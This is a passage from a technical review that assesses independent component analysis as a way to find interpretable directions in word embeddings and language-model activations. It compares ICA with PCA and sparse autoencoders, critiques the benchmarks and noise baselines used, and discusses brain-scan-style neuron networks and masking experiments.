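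Across all layers and several dictionary sizes, features with heavier tails had higher scores, but the correlation was weak. Cunningham and colleagues report a correlation with kurtosis of 0.24 in their text and 0.15 in their table, and a correlation with skewness of 0.19 in the text and 0.20 in the table. Kurtosis therefore accounts for 2% to 6% of the variance in the scores.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest why features should have heavy tails. Any direction picks up small contributions from the many other features active at the same time. By the central limit theorem, the sum of these contributions should be roughly Gaussian, so a direction that represents a feature should stand out by its heavy tails. They give this as the reason ICA did best among the alternatives to SAEs in their tests.

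But heavy tails may also raise the score directly. A heavy-tailed feature is strong in the five fragments chosen for high activations and nearly zero in the random ones, so even a vague explanation can predict much of the difference. To address this, Cunningham and colleagues repeated their comparison of methods with random fragments only. All scores fell, but the SAE features still scored highest. They did not repeat the correlation with kurtosis, where the problem matters most.

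The contrast is sharper in Liu and Han's sample of 150 components. The 127 that experts labelled with high confidence have a median excess kurtosis of about 24, while the 15 with a low-confidence label or none have a median of 1.0. Of the ten components with an excess kurtosis below 2, nine have a low-confidence label or none, compared with six of the other 140.

Heavy tails are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good label. A Gemma component for phrases that place an event in time, such as "during" followed by a date, has a high-confidence label and an excess kurtosis of only 1.2. Another Gemma component has an excess kurtosis of 75, but the annotators could say only that it responds to some apostrophes. A Qwen component with a value of 184 has a low-confidence label and seems to respond to a memorised string in a piece of code.

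The annotators could also see each component's kurtosis in the tool they used, which could have made them quicker to give up on components with low values. However, they could only have labelled these components if there was a pattern to find, and near-Gaussian components have no group of extreme tokens to suggest one.

Stopping FastICA earlier leaves the axes of word embeddings more Gaussian than they could be, so varying the number of iterations gives a rough test of whether less Gaussian axes are more coherent. Yamagiwa and colleagues found a DistRatio of 1.42 after 100 iterations, 1.47 after 200, 1.52 after 1,000 and 1.55 after 10,000. The axes became more coherent by this measure with more iterations, but DistRatio rises with an axis's top scores even if the words have nothing in common.

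### Could noise produce such tails?

Random directions would look Gaussian in almost any data set. This limits what can be concluded from the gap between ICA and random directions, which Liu and Han take as confirmation that ICA has found statistically exceptional directions. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) shows that most one-dimensional projections of a large set of high-dimensional vectors are close to Gaussian if the vectors have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular to one another, whatever other structure the data have. Row normalisation makes the lengths equal. *A concentration theorem for projections* (2012) explains how data very far from Gaussian can have almost Gaussian low-dimensional projections.

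ICA searches for the least Gaussian directions. Because it searches a huge number of them, it will find directions that look less Gaussian than a typical one even in pure noise. Its results should therefore be compared with the directions that the same search would find in noise.

How extreme those directions can be depends on the number of data points n and the number of dimensions d. When d/n grows without limit, some projection of the data comes as close as one likes to any chosen distribution with mean zero. This theorem is from Bickel, Kur and Nadler's *Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (2018), as stated in *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data* (2019). With far more dimensions than points, a search can therefore find clusters, spikes or any other shape in noise. When n/d instead grows without limit, all projections look Gaussian, as *Algorithmic threshold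 for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) explains. Zhou and Montanari's *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit* (2022) studies the range in between, where n and d grow in proportion.

Yamagiwa and colleagues use this theory to argue that the spikes they found are real. For the fastText vectors, d/n is 300/50,000 = 0.006, so a search through noise of the same size would be unlikely to find a clearly non-Gaussian axis.

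This argument applies to the overall shape of a distribution, but kurtosis can be large because of a single point. In whitened Gaussian noise, an axis aimed at a typical point gives that point a score of √d. The point alone then adds d²/n to the fourth moment, so d/n can be small while the kurtosis is not:

| Data | n | d | n/d | Excess kurtosis of an axis aimed at one noise point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
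| Word2vec, text8 | 115,058 | 300 | 384 | 0.8 |
| FastText, each language | 50,000 | 300 | 167 | 1.8 |
| BERT | 100,000 | 768 | 130 | 5.9 |
| GPT-2, one layer | 1,000,000 | 768 | 1,302 | 0.6 |
| Gemma, one layer | 1,000,000 | 2,304 | 434 | 5.3 |
| Gemma, token embeddings | 256,000 | 2,304 | 111 | 21 |
| GPT-2, smallest convergence test | 1,000 | 768 | 1.3 | 587 |

For a Gemma layer with 1,152 components, the last figure would be 1.3 instead of 5.3.

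These values are not a strict limit, because an axis that lies between several points could have a higher kurtosis. But FastICA is unlikely to choose such an axis, since a single point 48 standard deviations out, among a million, changes the average of log cosh by only about 0.00005. FastICA would therefore probably return axes with lower kurtosis from noise, though only a trial run could confirm this.

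The typical values are far too high to come from noise. The median English fastText axis has an excess kurtosis of 30, and the median high-confidence component in Liu and Han's sample has about 24. Noise could explain the tails of the components below 2, however. The embedding layer also needs more care than the other layers. Gemma's component for the word "kick" has an excess kurtosis of only 13, which five tokens with scores of about 29 would be enough to produce. The tokens form a sensible group because they include variants such as "Kick" and "kicks", but the kurtosis alone is not evidence of that.

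The simplest check is to fit ICA to half of the documents and compute the kurtosis of the same directions on the other half. A real component would keep most of its kurtosis, while the kurtosis of an axis aimed at one noise point would drop to zero. The split should be by document rather than by token, because nearby tokens share context. Word embeddings have a fixed vocabulary, so one could instead split the words at random, keeping variants such as singular and plural together.

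Another check is to run the whole procedure on Gaussian data with the same n and d and use the kurtosis values as the baseline. This Gaussian data has to match the noise in the real data closely. In simulations for brain imaging, *Group linear non-Gaussian component analysis with applications to neuroimaging* used 25 non-Gaussian components and noise that was correlated between neighbouring points. A test against uncorrelated Gaussian noise classed almost all components as non-Gaussian, while a version with correlated noise came much closer to 25.

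Language model activations have a similar problem. A million token positions from about 10,000 documents is about 100 per document, and activations within a document tend to be related, so the effective number of independent points is less than a million. The text8 data also contain exact duplicates, because frequent words fill many of the 115,058 rows. A word that fills 5% of the rows could alone give an axis an excess kurtosis of 15.

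### Unequal lengths, outliers and rare tokens

Tails that survive these checks could still have causes other than meaning. One is that some vectors are longer than others. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) shows that random projections can tend towards a mixture of Gaussians with different widths instead of a single Gaussian. Such a mixture has heavy tails in every direction. If L is the length of a vector, the excess kurtosis of a typical projection is about

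3·Var(L²)/(E(L²))².

If 10% of the word vectors are twice as long as the others, the unequal lengths alone give an excess kurtosis of only about 1.4. The lengths would have to be extremely unequal to reach the English median of 30. Unequal lengths would also affect the original coordinates and the PCA axes as much as the ICA axes, so they can't explain why the ICA axes are so much less Gaussian.

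In raw activations, the effect could be very large. If one token in 1,000 has an activation 50 times as long as the others, the formula gives a kurtosis of about 1,500. Every random direction could then look more exceptional than the "After" component. Row normalisation removes this effect, which is another reason Liu and Han's random directions look Gaussian.

After normalisation, a component could still single out outlier tokens, such as the first token of a text. A component that responded only to the first of every 1,000 tokens would have an excess kurtosis of about 995, even though it represented nothing about meaning. None of the 150 sampled components comes close, and the two that respond to a token's position have an excess kurtosis of only 11 and 12. Outliers at the start of a text therefore don't explain the heavy tails in general.

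Rare tokens are a more serious alternative explanation for the heavy tails. Any direction that separates one uncommon word from all others has heavy tails, and 54 of the 150 components respond mainly to the identity of the token, so their kurtosis may mostly reflect how often those words occur. One could test this by removing every occurrence of a component's top word and recomputing the component's kurtosis. Little of it would probably remain for "After", but most should remain for "Gaming language", which has an excess kurtosis of 31 and responds to many different words.

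Another comparison could use directions found without ICA. For each common token, one could subtract the average activation over all tokens from that token's average, then measure the kurtosis along the resulting direction after whitening. If these directions have tails as heavy as those of the word components, the kurtosis of the word components is not evidence that ICA finds anything in them beyond the identity of the token.

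## How do the components compare with principal components and SAE features in language models?

Readable labels and heavy tails do not show that ICA finds better directions than other methods. PCA is simpler and faster, and most researchers who look for directions in language models use SAEs. Two studies have compared all three methods on activations. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found SAE features easier to interpret than ICA components in most layers. In 2026, Liu and Han found ICA competitive with SAEs on one benchmark and better on part of another.

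### Three objectives

PCA looks for high-variance axes, ICA looks for non-Gaussian axes in whitened data, and an SAE tries to rebuild each activation from a few dictionary entries. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁, with c = ReLU(Mx + b) and x̂ = Mᵀc.

Here x is the activation, each row of M is the direction of one feature, and c lists how active each feature is. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations, so a larger α makes the SAE use fewer or weaker features. In practice the numbers in b are negative, so a feature stays at zero until the activation reaches far enough along its direction.

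Three features in a plane show how the objectives differ. Suppose their directions are 60 degrees apart, and they are independent, equally strong, rarely active and equally often positive and negative. The variance is the same along every axis, so PCA cannot single one out. The excess kurtosis is also the same along every axis, at half the value for a single feature, so ICA based on kurtosis cannot single one out either. Another measure of non-Gaussianity may have small peaks, but ICA can return only two perpendicular axes, so at most one can lie on a feature. An SAE with six entries, one for each direction and sign, can represent all three features.

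An SAE represents activations sparsely but reconstructs them imperfectly. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of the small model Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so the SAE had lost information that the model needed. A full set of ICA or PCA components loses no information because the transformation is exactly invertible, but nearly every component has a nonzero score on every token.

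### The 2023 comparison

Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE features with ICA components, principal components, random directions and the original coordinates of the residual stream in Pythia-70M, which has six layers and 512 dimensions. The SAEs had twice as many features as dimensions. The researchers ran the automated interpretability test from the previous section on 150 features from each method in each layer. They fitted PCA on as much data as they used to train the SAEs, but fitted ICA on only about 4 million residual activations because it converged more slowly.

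In the early layers, SAE features scored far higher than all the alternatives, but their lead shrank with depth. ICA scored about as high as the SAEs in layer 4 (counting from 0), and the SAEs were barely ahead in the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that late features may be more complex and easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. GPT-4 wrote its descriptions without information about that effect.

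They also checked two other explanations for the SAEs' lead. One is that an SAE feature is active only beyond a threshold distance, whereas an ICA or PCA component is active on half of the space. To test this, they let only K components be active on each token, with K equal to the average number of active features in an SAE of the same layer. This closed only a small part of the gap.

Dictionary size, the other possible explanation, does not account for the lower interpretability scores of the features ICA found in 2023. SAEs with fewer features than dimensions scored about as high as larger ones, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. ICA's limit of d components, often cited as its main disadvantage, does restrict how many features it can find.

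Liu and Han object that this comparison used scikit-learn's unoptimised FastICA on a CPU. Using a CPU would not in itself change the components, but stopping a fit before it converged would. Many of Liu and Han's own fits to raw GPT-2 activations failed to converge, so some of the Pythia fits may also have stopped early, but Cunningham and colleagues give no convergence figures. Liu and Han did not repeat the interpretability test with their improved fits, so it is unknown how much of the SAEs' lead would disappear.

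The signs of the components could also have lowered ICA's scores. Most word components have a nameable group of words at only one end, and Cunningham and colleagues do not describe a step that makes this end positive. If they scored only one arbitrary end of each component, about half of the ICA scores would come from the less meaningful end.

They also compared SAE features with principal components by editing a larger model, Pythia-410M. Their test sentences had the form "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the model should continue with "Bob". The aim was to make the model respond as if "Bob" had been "Vanessa" throughout. They ran the model on both versions and replaced selected feature activations from the first with those from the second:

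x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ (c̄ᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ)fⱼ,

where xᵢ is the activation at token i, fⱼ is the direction of feature j, and cᵢⱼ and c̄ᵢⱼ are its activations in the original and the changed sentence. A search algorithm chose which features to replace first.

Cunningham and colleagues found that, in layer 11, SAE features brought the model's predictions close to the target with fewer replacements and smaller edits than principal components did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. SAEs with a strong penalty could not bring the predictions as close to the target in the end, because they had lost more of the activation. The experiment did not include ICA, although it had been the best alternative to SAEs in their interpretability test.

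### Sparse probing

Liu and Han instead used two tests from a standard suite for SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, introduced the suite because earlier work had mostly judged SAEs by measures of unclear practical relevance. The first test, sparse probing, checks whether a few features contain enough information to recognise a concept. For the class "World" in a collection of news articles, it works as follows:

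1. Run the language model on articles from this class and from the other classes.
2. Compute all feature activations at one layer and average them over the tokens of each article.
3. Rank the features by how strongly their averages differ between "World" and the other classes in the training articles.
4. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, on the k highest-ranked features.
5. Measure its accuracy on articles that it has not seen.

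An ICA score can be negative, while an SAE feature's activation can't. Liu and Han therefore split each component score s into two features,

f⁺ = max(s, 0) and f⁻ = max(−s, 0).

The split matters because the test averages over tokens. If a component scores 6 on one token and −6 on another, the average is zero, as if the component had not responded at all. After the split into positive and negative sides, each side averages 3. Ranking the sides separately also makes it possible to select the meaningful side of a component without the other. Liu and Han split the principal components in the same way.

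They compared ICA with four alternatives:

- *Public SAEs*, such as Gemma Scope for Gemma and Qwen-Scope for Qwen.
- *Matryoshka SAEs*, which learn nested dictionaries, so that the first part of the dictionary also works alone. Liu and Han used only the first part, to test whether a smaller dictionary makes SAEs perform like ICA.
- *ITDA* (inference-time decomposition of activations), another way to build a dictionary with little training.
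- *PCA*.

ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and consistently better than PCA and ITDA in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. These results are averages over two layers of each model and eight data sets. The small Matryoshka dictionaries scored below ICA, but they were compared only at layer 12 of Gemma. A small dictionary alone therefore does not seem to explain ICA's result, although one layer is little evidence.

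Full sets of ICA and PCA components contain the same information, so ICA's advantage over PCA means that ICA concentrates more of the information useful to the probe in a few features, as it did for word embeddings.

### Targeted probe perturbation

A probe can be accurate even if its features also carry information about other concepts. The second test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), checks for this by removing features:

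1. Train one probe for each class, this time on the language model's activations.
2. For a target class, find the N features most closely associated with it.
3. Set these features to zero and rebuild the activation.
4. Measure how much worse each probe becomes.

The score is the drop in the target probe's accuracy minus the average drop in the other probes' accuracy. If removing ten features lowers the target probe's accuracy by 0.20 and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 0.05, the score is 0.15. Liu and Han rebuild an activation from ICA by recombining the two sides of each component as s = f⁺ − f⁻ and applying the writing matrix.

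With small and medium values of N, ICA scored higher than the public SAEs in all three models. Removing a few components damaged the target probe considerably and the other probes relatively little. With larger N, the SAEs scored about as well as ICA, and in some cases better. The project page *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations* attributes the change at N = 500 to the size of the ICA basis. A GPT-2 layer with all 768 components has 1,536 sides, so removing 500 takes away about a third of them, while 500 features are 1.5% of a dictionary with 32,768.

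The size difference could also explain why ICA does well with small N. A large dictionary may divide a broad class such as sports among separate features for football, tennis and cycling. Removing ten of these features leaves many others that still identify the class, whereas a single ICA component might cover several sports. In that case, ICA's advantage would come from having fewer directions and would be weak evidence that non-Gaussianity is a good way to choose them.

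Running TPP on small SAEs and on PCA would be the natural way to separate these explanations, but Liu and Han ran it only on ICA and the public SAEs. This left out the Matryoshka SAEs, which do best on TPP among seven SAE variants with 20 to 200 active features per token, according to Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page.

### Are these benchmarks reliable?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also co-wrote SAEBench, first ran each benchmark five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. With N = 50, the TPP score averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. By his calculation, two scores from single runs must differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable, which is nearly as large as the average score. With N = 500, the average score was 0.345 and the required difference was 0.039.

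He then measured TPP as SAEs trained. A useful measure of quality should rise as an SAE learns, but TPP fell for every SAE he tested when N was 50 or more.

His third check used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so that he could compare benchmark scores with the truth. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 entries each on these activations. Because such an SAE is too small to learn everything, Chanin assumes that it learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features and uses the rest as a control. To measure true quality, he paired the SAE's decoder directions with the known directions and averaged the cosines. The table gives the rank correlation between this measure and the benchmark scores:

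| Benchmark and target | Few features | More features | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 1, 4, 16), one frequent feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing (k = 1, 4, 16), a frequent feature combined with a rare one | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500), frequent features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500), rare features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

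With N = 10, TPP scores are unrelated to how well an SAE has learned the true directions. ICA does best against SAEs around this N. With larger N, the correlation is positive, but even higher for the rare features that the SAEs should not have learned. On a second measure of quality, which compares when features are active, the correlations for frequent features are negative at every N, from −0.69 to −0.49. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP.

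His results concern SAEs, and nobody has run the same checks on ICA. But a benchmark that cannot rank SAEs correctly is a poor basis for ranking ICA against them. ICA's lead on TPP and the SAEs' recovery at large N are therefore both weak evidence about which method is better. Liu and Han cite the audit and say they treat TPP as only one of several diagnostics.

Sparse probing did much better in the audit, although its scores can bunch near the maximum. With k = 16 and a single frequent feature as the target, nearly all of the trained SAEs had an accuracy above 0.99, while their average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two methods can therefore score almost equally on this test even if one has found the true directions much more closely, so a method described as "competitive with SAEs" may really be better or worse than them.

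Liu and Han used the standard version of the test, but a larger version could give a more conclusive comparison. This variant, called sae-probes, has 113 data sets, and Chanin found it to be the most reliable benchmark in his audit. With k = 1, two single-run scores need to differ by only 0.004 to be reliably different, compared with 0.035 in the standard version.

### Is matching an SAE a high standard?

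*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary probes. SAE probes sometimes did better on individual data sets, but combining them with ordinary probes brought no consistent gain over combining ordinary probes alone. SAEs also looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results. According to Chanin's summary, SAE probes did worse than plain logistic regression when training data were scarce, labels contained errors, or test data differed from the training data.

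Matching an SAE is therefore a low standard for someone who only wants an accurate classifier. An ICA component might still be useful for understanding what the classifier relies on, but sparse probing doesn't measure this. Kantamneni and colleagues also leave open whether SAEs are useful for other tasks.

According to Chanin, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) found that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. If so, a method could match SAEs on these tests without finding the model's own features. ICA consistently beats PCA in sparse probing, which is some evidence against this explanation of ICA's results, but principal components are not random directions. A closer control would whiten the activations as usual, apply a random rotation in place of FastICA's, and split the scores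 into two sides. Any difference from ICA would then be due to the search for non-Gaussian axes.

### Do ICA and SAEs find the same directions?

Two methods could score similarly on the benchmarks while finding entirely different directions, so Liu and Han compared the directions themselves. For each ICA component, they computed the cosine between its writing direction and every decoder direction of a public SAE for the same layer, and kept the largest absolute value. Most components overlapped moderately with their nearest SAE feature, though some overlapped very little and others a great deal. The median overlap was moderate at all depths.

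The largest of many cosines is never close to zero, even for unrelated directions. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d. Among N fixed directions, the largest absolute cosine is then roughly

√(2 ln(2N)/d).

The formula slightly overestimates the typical value. Gemma has d = 2,304, and the Gemma Scope dictionary in the probing test has about 16,000 features. With N = 16,384, the formula gives 0.095, while a more exact calculation gives a median of 0.085. GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, and its dictionary probably has 32,768 entries, since one of the matching SAE features is number 29,658. The formula then gives 0.17, and the exact median is 0.15. Qwen probably has 2,048 dimensions, judging by the component numbers, so the median would be about 0.09 for a dictionary of 12,000 to 33,000 features.

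Liu and Han list the components with the lowest, median and highest overlap among the 50 labelled ones from each model. They also checked whether the nearest SAE feature was active on the token where the component had its strongest response, and how it ranked among all SAE features there:

| Model | Component | Largest cosine | Chance level | Rank of the SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Water, Removed | 0.10 | 0.15 | inactive |
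| GPT-2 | After | 0.44 | 0.15 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | Conditional repetition | 0.75 | 0.15 | 14 |
| Gemma | 71 in No. | 0.09 | 0.09 | inactive |
| Gemma | Accusation of bad behavior | 0.43 | 0.09 | 33 |
| Gemma | Female-centered narrative | 0.73 | 0.09 | 3 |
| Qwen | Certain name | 0.08 | 0.09 | inactive |
| Qwen | Study protocol | 0.42 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Qwen | Either or, Whether or | 0.68 | 0.09 | 3 |

The lowest cosines are no better than chance, and GPT-2's, at 0.10, is clearly below chance. A cosine that low would be practically impossible if GPT-2's dictionary covered all directions evenly, so the dictionary must have relatively few entries near that component's direction.

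Liu and Han conclude that ICA also finds structure that no single SAE feature captures well. The three low-overlap components give mixed support. Two of them, "71 in No." and "Certain name", have low-confidence labels and an excess kurtosis of at most 1.0, so they may be arbitrary axes in a nearly Gaussian part of the space, with nothing for an SAE to capture. "Water, Removed" is a better example, because it has a high-confidence label and an excess kurtosis of 6.7. A comparison limited to components with high-confidence labels would show more clearly whether SAEs generally miss such components.

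The median cosines of 0.42 to 0.44 are far above chance for directions spread evenly over the space. But activations vary much more along some axes than others, and both methods' writing directions may favour those axes. If both sets of directions lay within the same 100 dimensions but had nothing else in common, the chance level would be about 0.4. The random rotation of the whitened data described above would be a fair baseline, because its writing directions favour high-variance axes as much as ICA's do.

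The activations are more convincing. In all six cases with a median or high overlap, the nearest SAE feature was active on the component's strongest token, and in five of them it ranked among the top 14. Only a small share of an SAE's features are active on any token, so six randomly chosen features would rarely all be active. But six tokens are a small sample, and each is the most extreme example for its component. Correlating each component's scores with its nearest SAE feature's activations over many ordinary tokens would measure agreement better.

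A cosine of about 0.44 is also ambiguous. It implies that the SAE direction accounts for only 19% of the squared length of the component's writing direction. But a component that is the sum of five equally strong, perpendicular SAE directions would have a cosine of 0.45 with each, so it would be closely related to the dictionary even though its nearest single feature matches it only moderately. One could test for this by reconstructing each writing direction from a few decoder directions and measuring how much remains unexplained.

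Liu and Han also used the close matches to question published labels. The website Neuronpedia labels the SAE feature nearest to "Female-centered narrative" as positive affirmations and encouragement. The feature's activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who loves books, travel, beauty and cheese, 77.0 on the same sentence rewritten to be about a man, and 40.75 on a sentence about a man who loves cars, football and video games. The published label does not predict these differences. However, changing the interests lowered the activation more than changing the gender did, so "female-centered" may not be quite the right description either.

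### Responses along one sentence

ICA and SAEs can find similar directions and still describe a text differently. Liu and Han returned to the sentence about Maya's visit to the bank, this time selecting the strongest ICA component and the strongest SAE feature in GPT-2 at every token and plotting each one across the whole sentence. Most of the SAE features peaked at a single token or a short span. Several ICA components changed more gradually, including some that stayed high from "bank" through "deposit" to "cash". Liu and Han conclude that SAEs bring out local events, while ICA brings out context that lasts over several words.

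Some of this contrast follows from how the two methods compute their activations. An SAE sets small responses to zero, so a feature that responds weakly to "deposit" and strongly to "bank" may appear as a single peak. ICA has no threshold, so it shows every weak response. The plot also divides each row by its own maximum, which hides how strong the weak responses are. A fair comparison would show the SAE's responses before the threshold, or set small ICA scores to zero as Cunningham and colleagues did in their control. If ICA components still responded over longer spans in that comparison, the two methods would be finding different kinds of directions.

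### How reproducible are the two methods?

If two runs with different random seeds produced different features, a researcher could not be sure that either set reflects the model. PCA avoids this problem because it has no random starting point and its axes are unique unless some have equal variance.

Chanin cites a 2025 study, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, in which Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features.

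Li and colleagues found that 21% to 39% of ICA components in word embeddings were stable. This looks similar to the result for SAE features, but the two are not comparable because the studies used different data and different definitions of a match. Liu and Han do not report a figure for language model activations. Their claim that ICA is stable is about the fitting procedure, and there is no evidence yet that ICA components are more reproducible than SAE features.

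Refitting ICA to the activations of one GPT-2 layer from ten starting points would take little compute and fill this gap. It would also make the overlap with SAEs easier to interpret. If the components that appear in every run are also the ones with close SAE counterparts, the two methods probably agree on the clearest features and differ mainly where the data do not determine the axes.

### What does each method cost?

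ICA's clearest advantage over SAEs is that it needs less data and computation. Liu and Han contrast it with Gemma Scope, whose developers trained hundreds of SAEs on 4 to 16 billion tokens each, saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, and used more than 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3. The ICA fits for Gemma use one million tokens per layer.

By a rough calculation, training an SAE on one layer takes about 1,700 times as many arithmetic operations as running FastICA. Each FastICA iteration performs two large matrix multiplications, which together take about 4nd² operations for n tokens and d components. With a million tokens, 2,304 components and the 50 iterations used in *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, the total is about 10¹⁵. An SAE with 16,384 features has 75 million weights, and training takes about six operations per weight and token, or 1.8 × 10¹⁸ for 4 billion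 tokens. If FastICA needed 228 iterations, the average in the GPT-2 convergence test, the ratio would still be about 370. The SAE also needs activations for 4,000 times as many tokens, and the language model must process every token to produce them.

However, much of the compute used for Gemma Scope went into covering several kinds of activations and many dictionary sizes. Cunningham and colleagues trained each of their small SAEs on 5 to 50 million activations in less than an hour on a single graphics card. For models that already have public SAEs, users don't have to train anything. Liu and Han mainly compare ICA with large public SAEs, which doesn't show whether ICA makes better use of limited data and training time. Testing that would require training an SAE on the same million activations for as long as FastICA takes and comparing the results.

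ICA also requires more computation for larger models, because the number of operations per token grows with the square of d. The current program has to hold all activations in memory at once. A million activations from Gemma take about 9 gigabytes at ordinary precision, and ICA Lens describes memory as an obstacle for models with 27 billion parameters or more. The project page has a tutorial for a single layer of one such model, Qwen3.6-27B.

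These requirements favour ICA for a first look at a model that has no trained SAEs, which is the use Liu and Han recommend. Where a good SAE already exists, the case for ICA depends on whether its components add anything, and the only evidence that they do is a single preprint with no random-rotation control. ICA Lens proposes combining the two methods, with ICA supplying a compact set of directions and an SAE adding the many features that do not fit into that set. It also notes that steering a model with ICA components has not been tested against strong alternatives.

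## What happens when a language model's neurons are analysed like brain scans?

Most of the studies so far use ICA to find directions and then examine which words or tokens score high on them. Liu and colleagues instead use it to find which neurons in a language model are active together, with a procedure borrowed from functional MRI. They treat a text as a session in the scanner, each token as a moment in time, and each neuron as a voxel. For every component, they keep the neurons with the largest weights and call this set a functional network, the term neuroscientists use for brain regions that tend to be active at the same time.

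In an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Zhao and colleagues did use real brain scans. They summarised the neurons of BERT and three generations of Llama as 64 activity patterns, with sparse dictionary learning instead of ICA, and used the patterns to predict brain activity in 59 people listening to a story. Liu and colleagues used no brain data, so their conclusion that language models contain networks like those of the human brain is only an analogy. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) extends the analogy to attention heads, again without ICA.

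### What counts as a neuron?

In most work on language models, a neuron is one of the hidden units between the MLP's two matrices. Liu and colleagues instead treat each coordinate of the MLP's output, which is added to the residual stream, as a neuron. By this definition, GPT-2 has 9,216 neurons across its 12 layers, and ChatGLM3-6B has 114,688.

Unlike voxels, which have fixed places in the brain, the coordinates of the residual stream are partly arbitrary. Rotating the stream could spread a component from 20 coordinates to hundreds without changing its scores, so a short list of neurons depends on the coordinate system as well as on the component. Neurons in different layers are also less separate than the name suggests, because those with the same number add to the same coordinate of the stream. GPT-2's 12 neurons numbered 300, for example, all add to one running total.

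The selection also favours neurons with large outputs. Liu and colleagues run FastICA on the tokens and take each network from the component's writing direction. Because scores have variance 1, the weight of neuron j in component k is

aₖⱼ = ρₖⱼσⱼ,

where ρₖⱼ is the correlation between the neuron's output and the component's score, and σⱼ is the neuron's standard deviation. A neuron with a standard deviation of 50 and a correlation of 0.2 has a weight of 10. A neuron with a standard deviation of 1 that follows the component perfectly has a weight of only 1. Scaling every neuron to the same variance beforehand would prevent this, but Liu and colleagues describe no such step. They find that most of the selected neurons lie in the later layers and infer that neurons there are more closely connected. Larger outputs in those layers would produce the same pattern.

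### Do the same networks recur?

Liu and colleagues used data sets of news articles, encyclopedia entries, mathematics problems and computer code. They pooled 100 samples from each data set and extracted 10 networks as templates. They then analysed another 100 samples one at a time and compared the resulting networks with the templates. The overlap of two networks is the number of neurons they share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. They counted an overlap above 0.2 as a match because, in their experience, such networks look reasonably similar.

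The table adds up the matches over all 10 templates:

| Model | News | Encyclopedia | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 294 | 743 | 658 | 1,021 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 178 | 173 | 111 | 186 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 4 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Matches between networks and templates are frequent in GPT-2 and almost absent in ChatGLM. In Qwen, two or three templates account for most of the matches in each data set, and many others have none. One GPT-2 template matched 208 networks from 100 encyclopedia samples, so some samples must have contained several networks that matched it.

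Liu and colleagues suggest that the analysis found fewer recurring networks in larger models because these models divide their functions more finely, and 10 components from a short text are too few to separate them. If so, longer texts and more components should produce more matches in ChatGLM, but Liu and colleagues give no counts from such a test. The three models also come from different developers, so the difference may not be due to size.

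The study doesn't compare the overlap with a chance baseline. Two random sets of 36 GPT-2 neurons would share 0.14 neurons on average, so random choice can't explain the matches. But random sets are too weak a baseline if the same high-variance neurons appear in most networks. Two networks of equal size reach an overlap of 0.2 when they share a third of their neurons, which is five neurons for networks of 15, the smallest size in the masking experiment below.

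The nearest thing to a baseline comes from *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), a later study of copied models. It compared the networks of LLaMA2-7B-chat with those of two models that have the same architecture but were trained from scratch on other data. The highest overlap between any two networks was 0.07 for one model and 0.11 for the other. However, separately trained models may have their largest outputs at different coordinates. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found extreme coordinates at different positions in two releases of BERT-base. A better baseline would apply the random rotation suggested for the comparison with SAEs to the 10 principal axes from each text.

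### Masking the networks

Liu and colleagues tested whether the networks matter by masking, or switching off, the neurons in each one. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort news articles by topic, which it did with an accuracy of 0.861. Masking one network of 36 neurons lowered accuracy to 0.575, and masking another of only 15 neurons, 0.16% of the total, lowered it to 0.675. Four of the 10 networks caused large drops when masked. Masking any of the other six, including the largest, which has 72 neurons, left accuracy at 0.839 or higher.

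They then masked all 10 networks together, which they say removes less than 2% of the neurons, and compared the result with masking a random 15%. The values are accuracies, except for SQuAD, which uses the F1 score:

| Task | Unmasked | Random 15% masked | Ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
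| Acceptability of sentences (CoLA) | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Matching questions to answers (QNLI) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
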